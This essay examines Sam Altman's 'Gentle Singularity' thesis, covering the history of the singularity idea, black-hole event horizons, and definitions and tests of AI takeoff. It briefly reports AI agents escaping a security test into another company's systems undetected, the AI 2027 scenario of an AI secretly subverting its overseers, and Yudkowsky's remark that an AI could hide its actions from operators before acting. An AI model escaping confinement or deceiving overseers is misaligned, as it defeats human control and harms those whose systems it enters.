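# "Past the event horizon": Sam Altman's gentle singularity thesis and its critics

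## The essay and the ideas behind it

*The Gentle Singularity* is a short essay that Sam Altman published on his personal blog on 10 June 2025. Altman is co-founder and chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. The essay is about the technological singularity, a predicted break in history that machines smarter than people would cause. Some authors define the break by the speed of change, others by its unpredictability, and others by machines that improve themselves. Altman thinks the break has already begun and is turning out to be mild.

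Altman writes from an unusual position because he sees new AI systems before the public does and his company, OpenAI, sells them. He says OpenAI is "before anything else" a company that researches superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in virtually every intellectual task.

### What Altman argues

Altman's essay opens, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In physics, an event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing can return. Altman uses the term for a point that humanity has passed, but he does not say what that point is or when humanity passed it. Forecasters use "takeoff" to mean the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and they call it slow or fast depending on how long it takes or how economic output grows along the way. Kahn (2025), in a Fortune column titled *Past the event horizon?*, defined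 takeoff differently, as the moment when AI begins to improve itself. He placed Altman in the slow, or at least slowish, camp and reported that some readers looked for a breakthrough behind the announcement while others called it hype.

Altman is struck by how ordinary the moment looks, "much less weird than it seems like it should be". Robots do not walk the streets, most people do not talk to AI all day, and people still die of disease. Yet he says people have built systems that are "smarter than people in many ways" and that raise their users' output. He also holds that "the least-likely part of the work is behind us", meaning the scientific insights that led to GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, and to o3, its 2025 model that works through a problem at length before it answers. He writes that those insights will take the field very far. He does not argue for this, but the claim matters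 because if superintelligence needs one more insight as rare as those, nobody can say how close it is.

Altman then gives a timetable. Agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, arrived in 2025 and could do "real cognitive work". Systems that reach novel insights will "likely" come in 2026, and robots that do tasks in the physical world "may" come in 2027. He writes that the 2030s "may not be wildly different" in the most important ways, since people will still love their families and swim in lakes. But in other ways, which he also calls very important, the decade will probably be unlike any earlier time, because intelligence and energy will become abundant.

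Altman reconciles the two by pointing to habit. People who marvelled that AI could write a beautiful paragraph soon wonder when it will write a beautiful novel, and after a correct medical diagnosis they start asking for the cure. "This is how the singularity goes: wonders become routine, and then table stakes," Altman writes. Table stakes are the minimum a player must put down to join a game. On this account, public indifference to a new ability is a sign of the singularity and no reason to doubt it.

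Altman reports that scientists say they are "two or three times more productive" than before AI, but he cites no survey or measurement. The use that matters most to him is AI research itself, which might turn up better algorithms or new kinds of computing hardware. If AI lets researchers do ten years' work in one year, or in a month, the rate of progress will be quite different. AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. This feedback, called recursive self-improvement, drives the process. Altman concedes that researchers using AI tools are a long way from an AI that rewrites its own code unaided, and he calls the present stage a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement. In a later statement, *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI wrote of getting "closer to systems capable of recursive self-improvement", which implies that such systems did not yet exist.

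Altman sees other loops in money and machinery. Revenue from AI pays for data centres, which run more powerful AI. Once people have built the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way", the robots could mine, drive and run factories, and so build more robots and more chip plants. Researchers at Forethought, who study the effects of advanced AI, separate AI that improves software from AI that improves chip technology and AI that expands chip production in *Three types of intelligence explosion*. They expect automation to reach software first, where the only long wait is for a new model to train, and chip production last, because a new plant takes so long to build. Altman touches on all three without separating them, although they would run at very different speeds. He thinks they lead to intelligence that costs little more than electricity. By his figure, the average ChatGPT query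 uses only about 0.34 watt-hours, what an oven draws in a little over a second.

Altman expects the pace to keep rising and people to keep up with it. He predicts "very hard parts like whole classes of jobs going away", but thinks a world growing rich so quickly could consider policies it could never afford before. He cites the industrial revolution as a precedent. He imagines a subsistence farmer of a thousand years ago, who would see many modern jobs as games well-fed people play to amuse themselves. Altman hopes the jobs of the far future will look just as fake to us and be just as satisfying to the people who do them.

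"Probably living through it will feel impressive but manageable," Altman concludes. His reason is that exponential growth, which has a constant doubling time, "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve". He asks readers to think back to 2020, when a forecast of something close to AGI by 2025 would have sounded wild, and to compare that with how the five years went. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work.) The comparison is fair, but nobody had superintelligence in those five years, so it is evidence only of how the approach felt.

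Late in the essay, Altman proposes a two-step plan for dealing with the dangers. The first step is to solve the alignment problem, which he describes as guaranteeing that AI systems act on "what we collectively really want over the long-term". His example of misalignment is the social media feed, whose algorithm serves a user's short-term preferences so well that it overrides the long-term ones. He offers no method for solving alignment. In the second step, the industry should make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". The essay ends with the wish "May we scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence."

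### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

Most of this vocabulary is decades older than OpenAI. The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have been the first to apply the word "singularity" to technology, though the remark survives only through his friend Stanislaw Ulam. In an obituary for the American Mathematical Society, Ulam (1957) recalled a conversation about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as we know them. The phrase had an exact meaning for both men, because in complex analysis an essential singularity is a point near which a function tends to no limit, finite or infinite. Ulam set the remark beside von Neumann's worry that later generations might stop caring about science, and did not connect it to intelligent machines.

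The British statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the process would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. His argument does not depend on that missed date, but it does require each generation's gain to be large enough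 to produce the next.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, connected von Neumann's term to Good's machine. The *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction traces the modern sense to a column he wrote for the magazine Omni in January 1983. Vinge wrote there that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Ten years later he developed the idea in a talk at a NASA symposium. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quoted Good's passage, including its proviso, and predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, though Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".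 He thought von Neumann had still been thinking of normal progress, whereas he himself saw superhuman intellect as the essence of the singularity. Without it he foresaw only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

Altman keeps part of Vinge's account and drops the rest. Like Altman, Vinge expected radical ideas to "quickly become commonplace" as the singularity drew near. He also spent a long part of his talk on what he called intelligence amplification, in which people become superhuman by working closely with computers. Altman's tools that multiply their users' output are a similar idea. But Altman's slow singularity, in which people still have their families and lakes, is close to the opposite of what Vinge had in mind. Vinge expected the singularity to arrive "faster than any technical revolution seen so far", perhaps surprising the researchers who set it off. He also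 held that the kind of machine Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

### Three schools in one essay

By 2007 people were using the word "singularity" so loosely that the American AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into three schools, and gave each a modest core claim and a bolder strong claim. He is not neutral, since he lists himself among the advocates of one school, the intelligence explosion. His scheme is still the most useful guide to Altman's essay, which contains ideas from all three schools.

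| School and advocate | Core claim | Strong claim | What Altman takes from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Ray Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change | Change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely | "One smooth curve"; forecasts for 2026 and 2027 |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds above the human level will make a future different in kind | Nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do, so the future past that point is unknowable | "Past the event horizon"; discoveries by 2035 that are "hard to even imagine" |
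| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can build still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement, and the ascent runs quickly to superintelligence | "Recursive self-improvement" in its larval form; robots that build robots |

The strong claim about the explosion uses the arithmetic of nuclear chain reactions. If each improvement triggers *k* others of about the same size, one improvement leads to 1 + *k* + *k*² + … improvements in all. The total approaches 1/(1 − *k*) when *k* is below 1 and grows without limit when *k* is 1 or more. Yudkowsky claims that self-improving AI would have a *k* above 1, "though not necessarily on a smooth exponential pathway".

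He complained that people mashed the schools together into "Singularity paste". He said the core claims support one another but the strong claims contradict one another. For example, someone might predict the world of 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Vinge's school denies that anyone can predict such a world, and Good's school expects progress to outpace the old curve once machines do the research.

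Altman can escape part of this charge. He takes little more than the image of the horizon from Vinge's school, which holds that the future beyond it is unknowable, whereas Altman predicts that people will still swim in that future. The conflict between the smooth curve and self-improvement is harder to resolve. If AI does a decade of research in a year, the doubling time shortens and growth is no longer exponential. Altman expected the change to feel manageable because the curve would look the same from every point along it. With a shrinking doubling time it would not, even if it had no jumps.

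### Altman's earlier versions

Altman had held the idea of a gradual singularity for years. In *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post, he wrote that people in Silicon Valley liked to guess what year humans and machines would merge, and that most guesses fell between 2025 and 2075. He suspected that they had stopped saying "singularity" partly because the word "implies a single moment in time", whereas the merge looked gradual, and "gradual processes are hard to notice". He believed the merge had already started. In his view, phones controlled what people did, social media feeds determined how they felt, and search engines determined what they thought. He also saw people and AI as co-evolving, with people building more computing power and AI finding ways to make better chips. He returned to this idea in 2025, writing that "the merge happens slowly" and that some people will choose to "plug in".

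The earlier post is darker. Altman called a merge "probably our best-case scenario", arguing that two species that both want to be dominant will end up in conflict. Otherwise, humanity might serve as the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade away. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. He asked for worldwide coordination and warned that "double exponential functions get away from you fast", because he saw both computer hardware and the number of people working on AI growing exponentially. The mathematics is loose, since multiplying two exponentials gives a single, steeper exponential, while a double exponential needs an exponent that itself grows exponentially. But he clearly feared runaway growth, and he expresses no such fear when he discusses the curve in 2025.

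*Planning for AGI and beyond*, which Altman wrote for OpenAI in 2023, falls between the two. In it he wrote that takeoff "could be slow or fast", and that many at the company thought an early AGI followed by a slow takeoff was the safest combination, in part because starting early would leave less spare computing power available for a sudden advance. Two years later Altman describes a slow takeoff as what is happening, rather than as an outcome to prefer and work for.

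In January 2025 he posted a six-word story on X: "near the singularity; unclear which side." *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman rings in 2025 with cryptic, concerning tweet* (Fox Business, 2025) reported that he explained a few minutes later that the story was about either the simulation hypothesis, the idea that humans live inside a computer simulation, or "the impossibility of knowing when the critical moment in the takeoff actually happens". About two weeks later he was trying to calm rumours that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*). By June he was sure which side humanity was on, and by July 2026 he was saying "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). The January explanation does not strictly contradict the essay, because one can know that a moment has passed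 without knowing when it came. The story itself is harder to reconcile with it, and Altman never says what he learned in those five months that made him sure which side humanity was on.

### The thesis in five claims

The gentle singularity thesis is that the takeoff to superintelligence has begun, follows one smooth curve, and will be manageable for those living through it. It contains five claims, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

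1. Humanity has passed a threshold, which Altman calls the event horizon.
2. The takeoff to superintelligence has started.
3. Progress, past and future, follows one smooth exponential curve.
4. AI is already improving AI, in a form that still depends on human researchers.
5. Living through the change will, "probably", feel manageable.

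## What "past the event horizon" can mean

The first of these claims borrows a term that the physicist Wolfgang Rindler coined in the 1950s. In physics, an event horizon is the edge of a region from which no signal can ever reach the outside. Because of the word "ever", knowing whether a flash of light will get out requires knowing everything that will happen along its path, however far in the future.

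### A boundary that no instrument can find

Matt Visser (2014), in *Physical observability of horizons*, uses an imaginary laboratory in empty space to illustrate the difficulty. A thin spherical shell of dust surrounds the laboratory and collapses under its own weight. A uniform shell exerts no net gravity on anything inside it, so the instruments give the same readings as they would without the shell. Visser makes the shell heavy enough to form a black hole whose radius is larger than the laboratory's radius plus the distance light travels during the experiment. He times the collapse so that the shell reaches that radius just as the experiment ends. Light that left the laboratory during the experiment has not yet travelled that far, so it can never escape. The laboratory was therefore inside an event horizon throughout the experiment, but the space around it was flat and its staff had no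 way to detect the horizon.

The same holds for real black holes. *Singularities, black holes, and cosmic censorship* (2021) concludes that no local measurement can ever locate an event horizon. It adds that nobody can know now how the dark shadow in the image of the black hole M87* relates to that object's event horizon. Where the horizon lies also depends on later events. Visser imagines a second shell, made of hypothetical negative-mass dust, that falls in afterwards and cancels the first. The black hole disappears, and the event horizon turns out not to have been where one would have put it. According to *Black Holes Inside and Out 2024* (2024), only "omniscient super observers" could detect an event horizon.

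Physicists who want something measurable use the apparent horizon, the surface at which light aimed outward makes no outward progress at that moment. Visser explains that a laboratory of finite size can detect an apparent horizon by measuring tidal forces and the angle at which vertical lines converge. The apparent horizon coincides with the event horizon in a black hole that never changes, but the two can be far apart while a black hole is still forming.

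Taken literally, Altman's opening sentence claims something nobody could have known in June 2025, because its truth depends on later events. Nobody should hold a metaphor to that standard, but a usable version of the claim needs something like an apparent horizon, a condition that people can check now.

### How a fall can feel like nothing

Altman's image is better suited to his other point, that the moment feels ordinary. A person who falls feet first towards a black hole feels a stretch, because gravity pulls harder on the feet than on the head. Pinochet (2022), in *The little robot, black holes, and spaghettification*, calculates this tidal stretch from Newton's law of gravity, which here gives essentially the same result as general relativity. At a distance *r* from a mass *M*, the difference in acceleration across a body of height *L* is about 2*GML*/*r*³, where *G* is the gravitational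 constant. The horizon of a black hole that does not rotate lies at *r* = 2*GM*/*c*², where *c* is the speed of light. Putting that distance into the first formula gives

stretch at the horizon ≈ *c*⁶*L* / (4*G*²*M*²)

A heavier black hole stretches a body less at its horizon, because the horizon lies farther out, where gravity changes more gradually from one point to the next.

The stretch at the horizon is much weaker for larger black holes. For a body two metres tall and a black hole of 10 solar masses, it is about 2 × 10⁸ m/s², some twenty million times the Earth's gravity, and would tear the body apart long before it reached the horizon. For a black hole of 4 million solar masses, about the mass of Sagittarius A* at the centre of the Milky Way, it is about 1.3 × 10⁻³ m/s², less than a seven-thousandth of the Earth's gravity and too weak to feel.

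Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, used the event horizon image in 2026 when Business Insider asked him about the singularity. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he said that someone who falls into a black hole will at some point "glide over the hole's event horizon" and be cut off from the rest of the universe for good, yet to that person "everything still seems the same as before". This is a fair answer to the argument that nothing can have happened because life goes on as usual, but it gives no reason to think that something has happened, since an astronaut still outside the horizon feels just as comfortable. Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. He compared today's AI to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job", because it does not keep learning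 from its work.

The comparison also leaves out the rest of the fall. Inside the horizon, the inward direction plays the role of time, as *A short course in general relativity* (2026) explains, so the singularity lies ahead of the faller the way tomorrow does. The course gives the time from the horizon to the singularity as π*GM*/*c*³, which is about a minute for 4 million solar masses and nearly two days for 10 billion. This is an upper limit, and *No Way Back* (Lewis and Kwan, 2007) found that a faller with a rocket can use it to prolong the fall, but not beyond that limit.

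The fall also stays uneventful almost to the end. A person who fell in, starting from rest far away, would have about 26 seconds inside a black hole of 4 million solar masses. By the same tidal formula, the stretch on a two-metre body would reach the strength of Earth's gravity only about 0.3 seconds before the singularity, and would then grow without limit. Altman's prediction that "living through it" will be manageable covers the whole fall, so an uneventful crossing is no evidence for it.

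There is an exception in an idealised case. *A Plunge into the Chasm* (2026) calculates the tides on an observer who falls along the axis of a rotating black hole. Above a certain mass, the observer could reach the singularity without the tides tearing them apart. For a hole with the mass and spin of Sagittarius A*, the tides would have "essentially no impact". So physics does allow a gentle singularity, at least in theory, given enough mass, enough spin and the right path in. Someone who knew only that they had crossed a horizon could not tell whether they were heading for a gentle singularity or a destructive one.

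### Three readings

When Altman said in July 2026 that humanity was now in the singularity, news outlets defined the term differently. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) called it "the moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution" and reported that the people building frontier AI increasingly believe they have passed its event horizon. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* described it as a threshold beyond which humans cannot predict the technology's advance. Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says AI has entered 'singularity'* defined it as the moment when AI surpasses human intelligence and becomes "increasingly difficult to control".

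"Past the event horizon" can mean the same three things: that nobody can stop the process any more, that nobody can see what lies beyond this point, or that progress will now continue without new effort from people. Each reading needs its own test, and a person can accept one and reject the other two without contradiction.

### Can anyone still stop it?

Irreversibility is the meaning closest to the physics, and probably the one most readers take from the phrase. Whether development is irreversible in this sense depends on whether the people who control the laboratories, chips and power supplies could halt it if they decided to.

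In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of the AI industry, writes that "we can still perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to." He thinks greed is the main reason people don't. He also addresses the most alarming evidence against his view. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be confined to a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Marcus replies that a human at OpenAI launched the test and that a physical firewall would have prevented the break-in. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, told Live Science much the same, blaming incompetent isolation of the test environment. They may well be right about the cause, but an off switch is only useful if operators notice that they need it, and nobody detected the agents' escape at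 the time.

The usual reply to Marcus is that a company that stops on its own loses customers and researchers to its rivals, while AI advances almost as fast without it. Every company may prefer that all of them stop, but each may still do better by continuing, whatever the others do. Governments that see AI as a source of military power are in the same position. A stop would therefore have to be collective, and nobody will join one without a way to check that the others are complying.

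In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, gave odds of roughly 25–30% to a future in which countries coordinate, hardware verification enforces their agreements on AI development, and democratic processes decide what values superintelligent systems should have. That future involves much more than a stop, so the odds of a stop alone could be different. But Kokotajlo, despite his worries, evidently did not think the matter was already settled.

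Marcus and those who reply to him are largely answering different questions. He is talking about what is physically possible, while the argument from competition is about what is politically likely. A ship inside a black hole's event horizon cannot escape, whatever its crew decides, but stopping AI development is physically possible. Training a frontier model takes huge data centres, a great deal of electricity and a skilled staff, and a determined government can find all of these and shut them down. How likely that is depends on what people decide, and the belief that it is already too late makes it less likely. Altman himself has acted as though restraint were possible. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, and in September he backed a rival's call for the industry to slow down.

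Existing AI cannot be undone, because researchers cannot unlearn methods they have published and no company can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that make it work. The same is true of most inventions. This permanence means that AI of roughly today's ability is here to stay, which is a much smaller claim than that superintelligence is bound to follow.

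Altman does not discuss stopping in the essay, let alone argue that it is impossible. He does leave a lot for people to decide. He wants society to settle the "broad bounds" within which people may use AI, and to start that conversation as soon as possible. One could reconcile this with irreversibility by saying that superintelligence is certain to arrive but people can still set the terms. The essay is consistent with that view, but little in it beyond the opening metaphor suggests that Altman holds it.

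### Forecasts from the far side

Vinge used "singularity" to mean a point beyond which the future can't be predicted. One can test whether such a point has been passed by comparing forecasts made before the supposed crossing with what happened afterward. If the crossing was real, the forecasts should be close to worthless.

Altman's forecasts for 2026, 2027 and the 2030s can be used to test whether the future has become unknowable, and someone who believed it had would have no reason to make them. The first has held up reasonably well. Altman expected 2026 to bring systems that reach novel insights, and Axios reported that by August of that year OpenAI was telling officials in Washington that its new model Astra had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. That was the company's own account, and one success for a forecast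 hedged with "likely" is weak evidence, but it does count against a horizon in Vinge's sense. So does Altman's remark near the end of the essay that "most of the path in front of us is now lit".

Altman says that nobody knows how far beyond human-level intelligence AI can go, and he finds it hard even to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035. If the horizon is the limit of prediction, this places it about ten years ahead, so humanity has not reached it yet. The physics does not support him either, because an event horizon hides the inside from people who are still outside, but those who have crossed it can look around. If humanity had passed such a horizon by 2025, the world of 2025 should have been surprising, but Altman says it is less weird than he expected.

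### Growth that needs no new effort

The remaining possibility is that progress has begun to sustain itself. If so, the threshold must lie in what drives the growth, such as a handover of the work from people to machines, rather than in the shape of Altman's curve, which looks the same from every point. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, pointed out to Live Science that an exponential curve always looks steep ahead and flat behind, so this view is no evidence that the present is a critical point. Altman uses the same fact to reassure his readers.

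Growth can reinforce itself without sustaining itself. Suppose, as in Yudkowsky's chain reaction, that each improvement to AI leads AI to make *k* more without human help. If *k* is 0.9, every improvement that people make leads to ten in all. Progress would look very fast, but it would die away once people stopped contributing. If *k* is 1 or more, progress would continue without them. An observer therefore can't tell from the speed of progress alone which kind of growth is under way.

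Testing whether AI progress has become self-sustaining would require measuring how fast AI is improving, how much human research effort and money is going in, and how much of the improvement AI produced by itself, then seeing what happens when the human share falls. If halving that share roughly halves the rate of progress, AI is an amplifier of human work, however powerful. If progress hardly slows, it has become self-sustaining. Impressive results from a laboratory that is also hiring researchers and buying chips cannot settle the question. A company in a race is unlikely to run the experiment, but comparing projects that use very different mixes of people and AI might give a rough estimate.

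Public evidence suggests that AI amplifies human research, however strong the feedback loop is. Axios reported that, as of August 2026, people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) similarly objects that AI cannot yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter. Crowcroft goes further and doubts that any of this is new, because people have used tools to make better tools since the age of flint, and programmers have long used compilers, which translate code into instructions a machine can run. His examples show that a feedback loop is not enough for an explosion, but they do not show that AI will always behave like a compiler, since compilers do not propose experiments.

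Even so, this is the reading Altman's text supports best. He writes "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", as if the second statement explained the first. Later he writes that "from here on" the tools people have already built will help them find further insights and create better AI. The phrase "from here on" is the closest he comes to saying what changed at the horizon. The loops he sees in investment and robot-building also fit this reading.

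He claims only the weaker kind of loop, though. His "larval" stage still needs human researchers, and he says OpenAI has "a lot of work" ahead. The process he describes reinforces itself but still depends on people at every step, so people could interrupt it, and it is not an event horizon in the physicist's sense. On this reading, being past the horizon means only that a takeoff has started, so the essay's first claim adds nothing to its second.

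## Has a takeoff started? Definitions and tests

If being past the horizon means only that a takeoff has started, the thesis depends on its second claim. Forecasters use "takeoff" in at least three senses, and they disagree about both what marks its start and what counts as slow. Altman does not say which sense he means, and his claim is true in some senses and false in others.

### From human level to superintelligence

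The oldest of the three definitions comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, a post that grew out of a 2019 summer programme for AI safety researchers, Bostrom measures a takeoff by the time between human-level AI and superintelligent AI. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, lists his three speeds: slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). Bostrom thought a slow takeoff should be reasonably safe, because humanity would have time to coordinate and solve the alignment problem.

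By Bostrom's definition, which starts the takeoff at human-level AI, it had not begun when Altman announced it. He wrote in June 2025 that the world had "something close to AGI". Eight months later, at a public conversation in New Delhi, he still called AGI "pretty close at this point", according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* (2026). In August 2026, Axios reported that Google's leaders were signalling that AGI was within reach, which also implies that it had not yet arrived.

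Altman could answer that AI doesn't reach human level on a particular date, because today's systems outdo most people at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy. By 2025, The Decoder reported, OpenAI no longer expected AGI to arrive in one dramatic breakthrough and had begun to treat it as a continuous process. This is a fair criticism of Bostrom's use of human-level AI as the starting point. But it also makes Altman's claim that the takeoff has started harder to defend, because it is difficult to show that a process has started if it has no clear beginning.

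In September 2025 Altman told the newspaper Die Welt that within "another couple of years" AI might well make scientific discoveries that people could not make on their own, and that this would start to feel like "something we could properly call superintelligence" (Fortune, 2025). He also said he would be very surprised if, by 2030, no model could do things that people cannot. If AI was near the human level in 2025 and becomes superintelligent between 2027 and 2030, the transition takes two to five years, which is moderate on Bostrom's scale. A slow takeoff on that scale would still be under way in the 2040s, so Kahn's label for Altman, slow or at least slowish, fits only on some other scale.

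### Counting doublings of world output

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, defined a slow takeoff in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He similarly expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. This test doesn't require agreement on when AI reaches the human level, and Christiano thought output was a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military ones.

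At a steady growth rate *g*, the time that output takes to double is

years to double = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

World output has lately grown by roughly 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling in eight years requires growth of 9% a year, doubling in four years requires 19%, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Growth would have to be about six times as fast as it is now for output to double in four years, and no such acceleration has happened.

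A slow takeoff could still be hard to notice until late, as *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows with a simple model. Suppose AI can replace human labour completely, so that total output is what people produce plus what AI produces, and AI's output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of total output then begins when AI produces as much as people do. The table follows this model, with human output growing at 3% a year and set to 100 when that doubling begins.

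| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years before | 88.8 | 1.2 | 90.1 | 4% |
| 3 years before | 91.5 | 3.7 | 95.2 | 6% |
| 2 years before | 94.3 | 11.1 | 105.4 | 11% |
| 1 year before | 97.1 | 33.3 | 130.4 | 24% |
| One-year doubling begins | 100 | 100 | 200 | 53% |
| 1 year after | 103 | 300 | 403 | 102% |

Total output more than doubles in the four years before the one-year doubling, so this takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. But at the start of those four years, AI supplies little more than 1% of output, and most people would see the 4% growth as a good year. Nearly two-thirds of the four-year increase comes in the last year. The result depends on AI output tripling each year. If it grew tenfold each year instead, the economy would grow by only about a quarter in the four years before the one-year doubling, and the takeoff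 would be fast.

An ordinary-looking 2025 is therefore equally compatible with the first year of a slow takeoff, the run-up to a fast one, or no takeoff at all. Christiano's test can sort takeoffs by speed only after the doublings have happened, so it cannot confirm an announcement that one has started.

The word "slow" can also mislead. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects that people in this debate use it to mean smooth or continuous, though a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than an abrupt one. The researcher Tom Davidson built a model of such a takeoff in 2023. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, AI in this model takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.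 The summary compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, which is also a continuous slope. Altman finds the smoothness of the curve reassuring, but a smooth rise from 20% of jobs to all of them in three years would be hard to call manageable.

Output is also a weak measure of AI because a thousandfold difference in what AI can do might barely change it. If AI makes half of what people buy ten times cheaper and leaves other prices alone, the whole basket costs 55% of what it did. If AI makes that half ten thousand times cheaper, the basket still costs just over 50%, because the half whose price didn't change now makes up almost the entire bill.

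### When AI begins to do the research

The third usage dates takeoff from when AI begins to automate AI research, regardless of the economic effects. Kahn uses the word this way, and so does *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and co-authors published two months before Altman's essay. In the scenario, AI becomes a superhuman programmer, then a superhuman AI researcher, then superintelligent, all within months in 2027, because each stage of automation shortens the next. Along the way, one generation of AI secretly begins to subvert its overseers while it prepares to shape its successor. Kokotajlo and the co-authors consider their dates highly uncertain.

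This usage fits Altman's text best, since his claim of "larval" self-improvement is about research. Whether the claim is true in this sense depends on how much automation counts as a start. Fortune (2026) reported that by September 2026 agents had taken on a good deal of OpenAI's research work, and that some internal teams had stopped holding office hours for technical problems because agents now handled much of that work. People still set the research priorities, and they stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. If help with research is enough, the takeoff has started, though programmers were getting some help from AI well before 2025. If AI has to take over the research, as it does in *AI 2027*, the takeoff had not started in June 2025, and by OpenAI's own account it still hasn't.

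The sense of "takeoff" that best supports Altman's second claim gives little support to his fifth, that living through the change will feel manageable. It covers takeoffs of any length, and in the best-known scenario based on it, AI goes from superhuman programming to superintelligence within a year.

### Close to superintelligence, and little has changed

Altman opens by saying that humanity is close to building superintelligence and that the world is much less weird than one would expect. Together, these claims pose a problem for the idea of a gentle takeoff.

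1. In a slow takeoff of Christiano's kind, AI changes the economy a great deal before superintelligence arrives.
2. Superintelligence is close.
3. So far, AI has changed life little.
4. Most of the change must therefore fit into the short time that remains, or come after superintelligence. Either way, the takeoff is fast.

The first premise follows almost directly from the definition if we also assume that superintelligence would soon lead to a year in which output doubles. Christiano assumed something similar. He expected a slow takeoff because before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, which would transform the world nearly as much. He guessed that this weaker AI might raise growth to 50% a year, probably some years before the most powerful systems arrived. Those systems would emerge in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening".

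The second premise depends on what "close" means. Suppose that superintelligence arrives at the end of 2028 and the first one-year doubling begins immediately. If output grew by 3% in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by about 37% in each of the next two years to double over the four years. If superintelligence arrives at the end of 2030, a slow takeoff is still possible, but growth would have to average 19% a year from the start of 2027. Altman's "couple of years" from September 2025 leaves less time than either of these dates.

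Altman himself states the third premise, and his later remarks support it. According to Fortune, he said in the Die Welt interview that he could "easily imagine" AI doing 30% to 40% of the economy's tasks "in the not very distant future". He was forecasting a very large change, nearly all of which had yet to happen.

The argument is sound within its limits, but a reader can accept it without concluding that a fast takeoff is coming. Someone persuaded by Christiano's reasoning could take the lack of visible change as evidence against the second premise. If weaker AI should transform the world before superintelligence arrives, and it has not done so, superintelligence is probably further off than Altman thinks.

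Yudkowsky would accept the second premise and expect little economic warning of a takeoff. In 2021, in a long written exchange with Christiano about Christiano's essay, he said he mainly expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until superintelligence killed everybody within seconds. He granted that every invention has forerunners but denied that they have a proportionate effect. He pointed out that an almost-critical nuclear pile existed in Chicago an hour before the first critical one and produced no useful power. Chimpanzees, similarly, have at least 95% of what he called humans' "brain tech" but far less than 10% of humans' effect on the planet. He added that an AI able to hide 95% of its actions from its operators would have reason to wait, whereas one able to hide all of them could act, so a small gain in ability might produce a sudden change in behaviour.

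Christiano had already answered the chimpanzee example in his essay. He argued that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers will make AI as useful as they can at every stage, so its usefulness should rise more evenly. Yudkowsky replied that this shows only that AI might develop differently from human intelligence, not that it will develop smoothly. Since then, companies have found paying uses for AI at every level of ability, as Christiano expected, but world output has stayed on its old trend, as Yudkowsky expected.

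### Laboratories ahead of the economy

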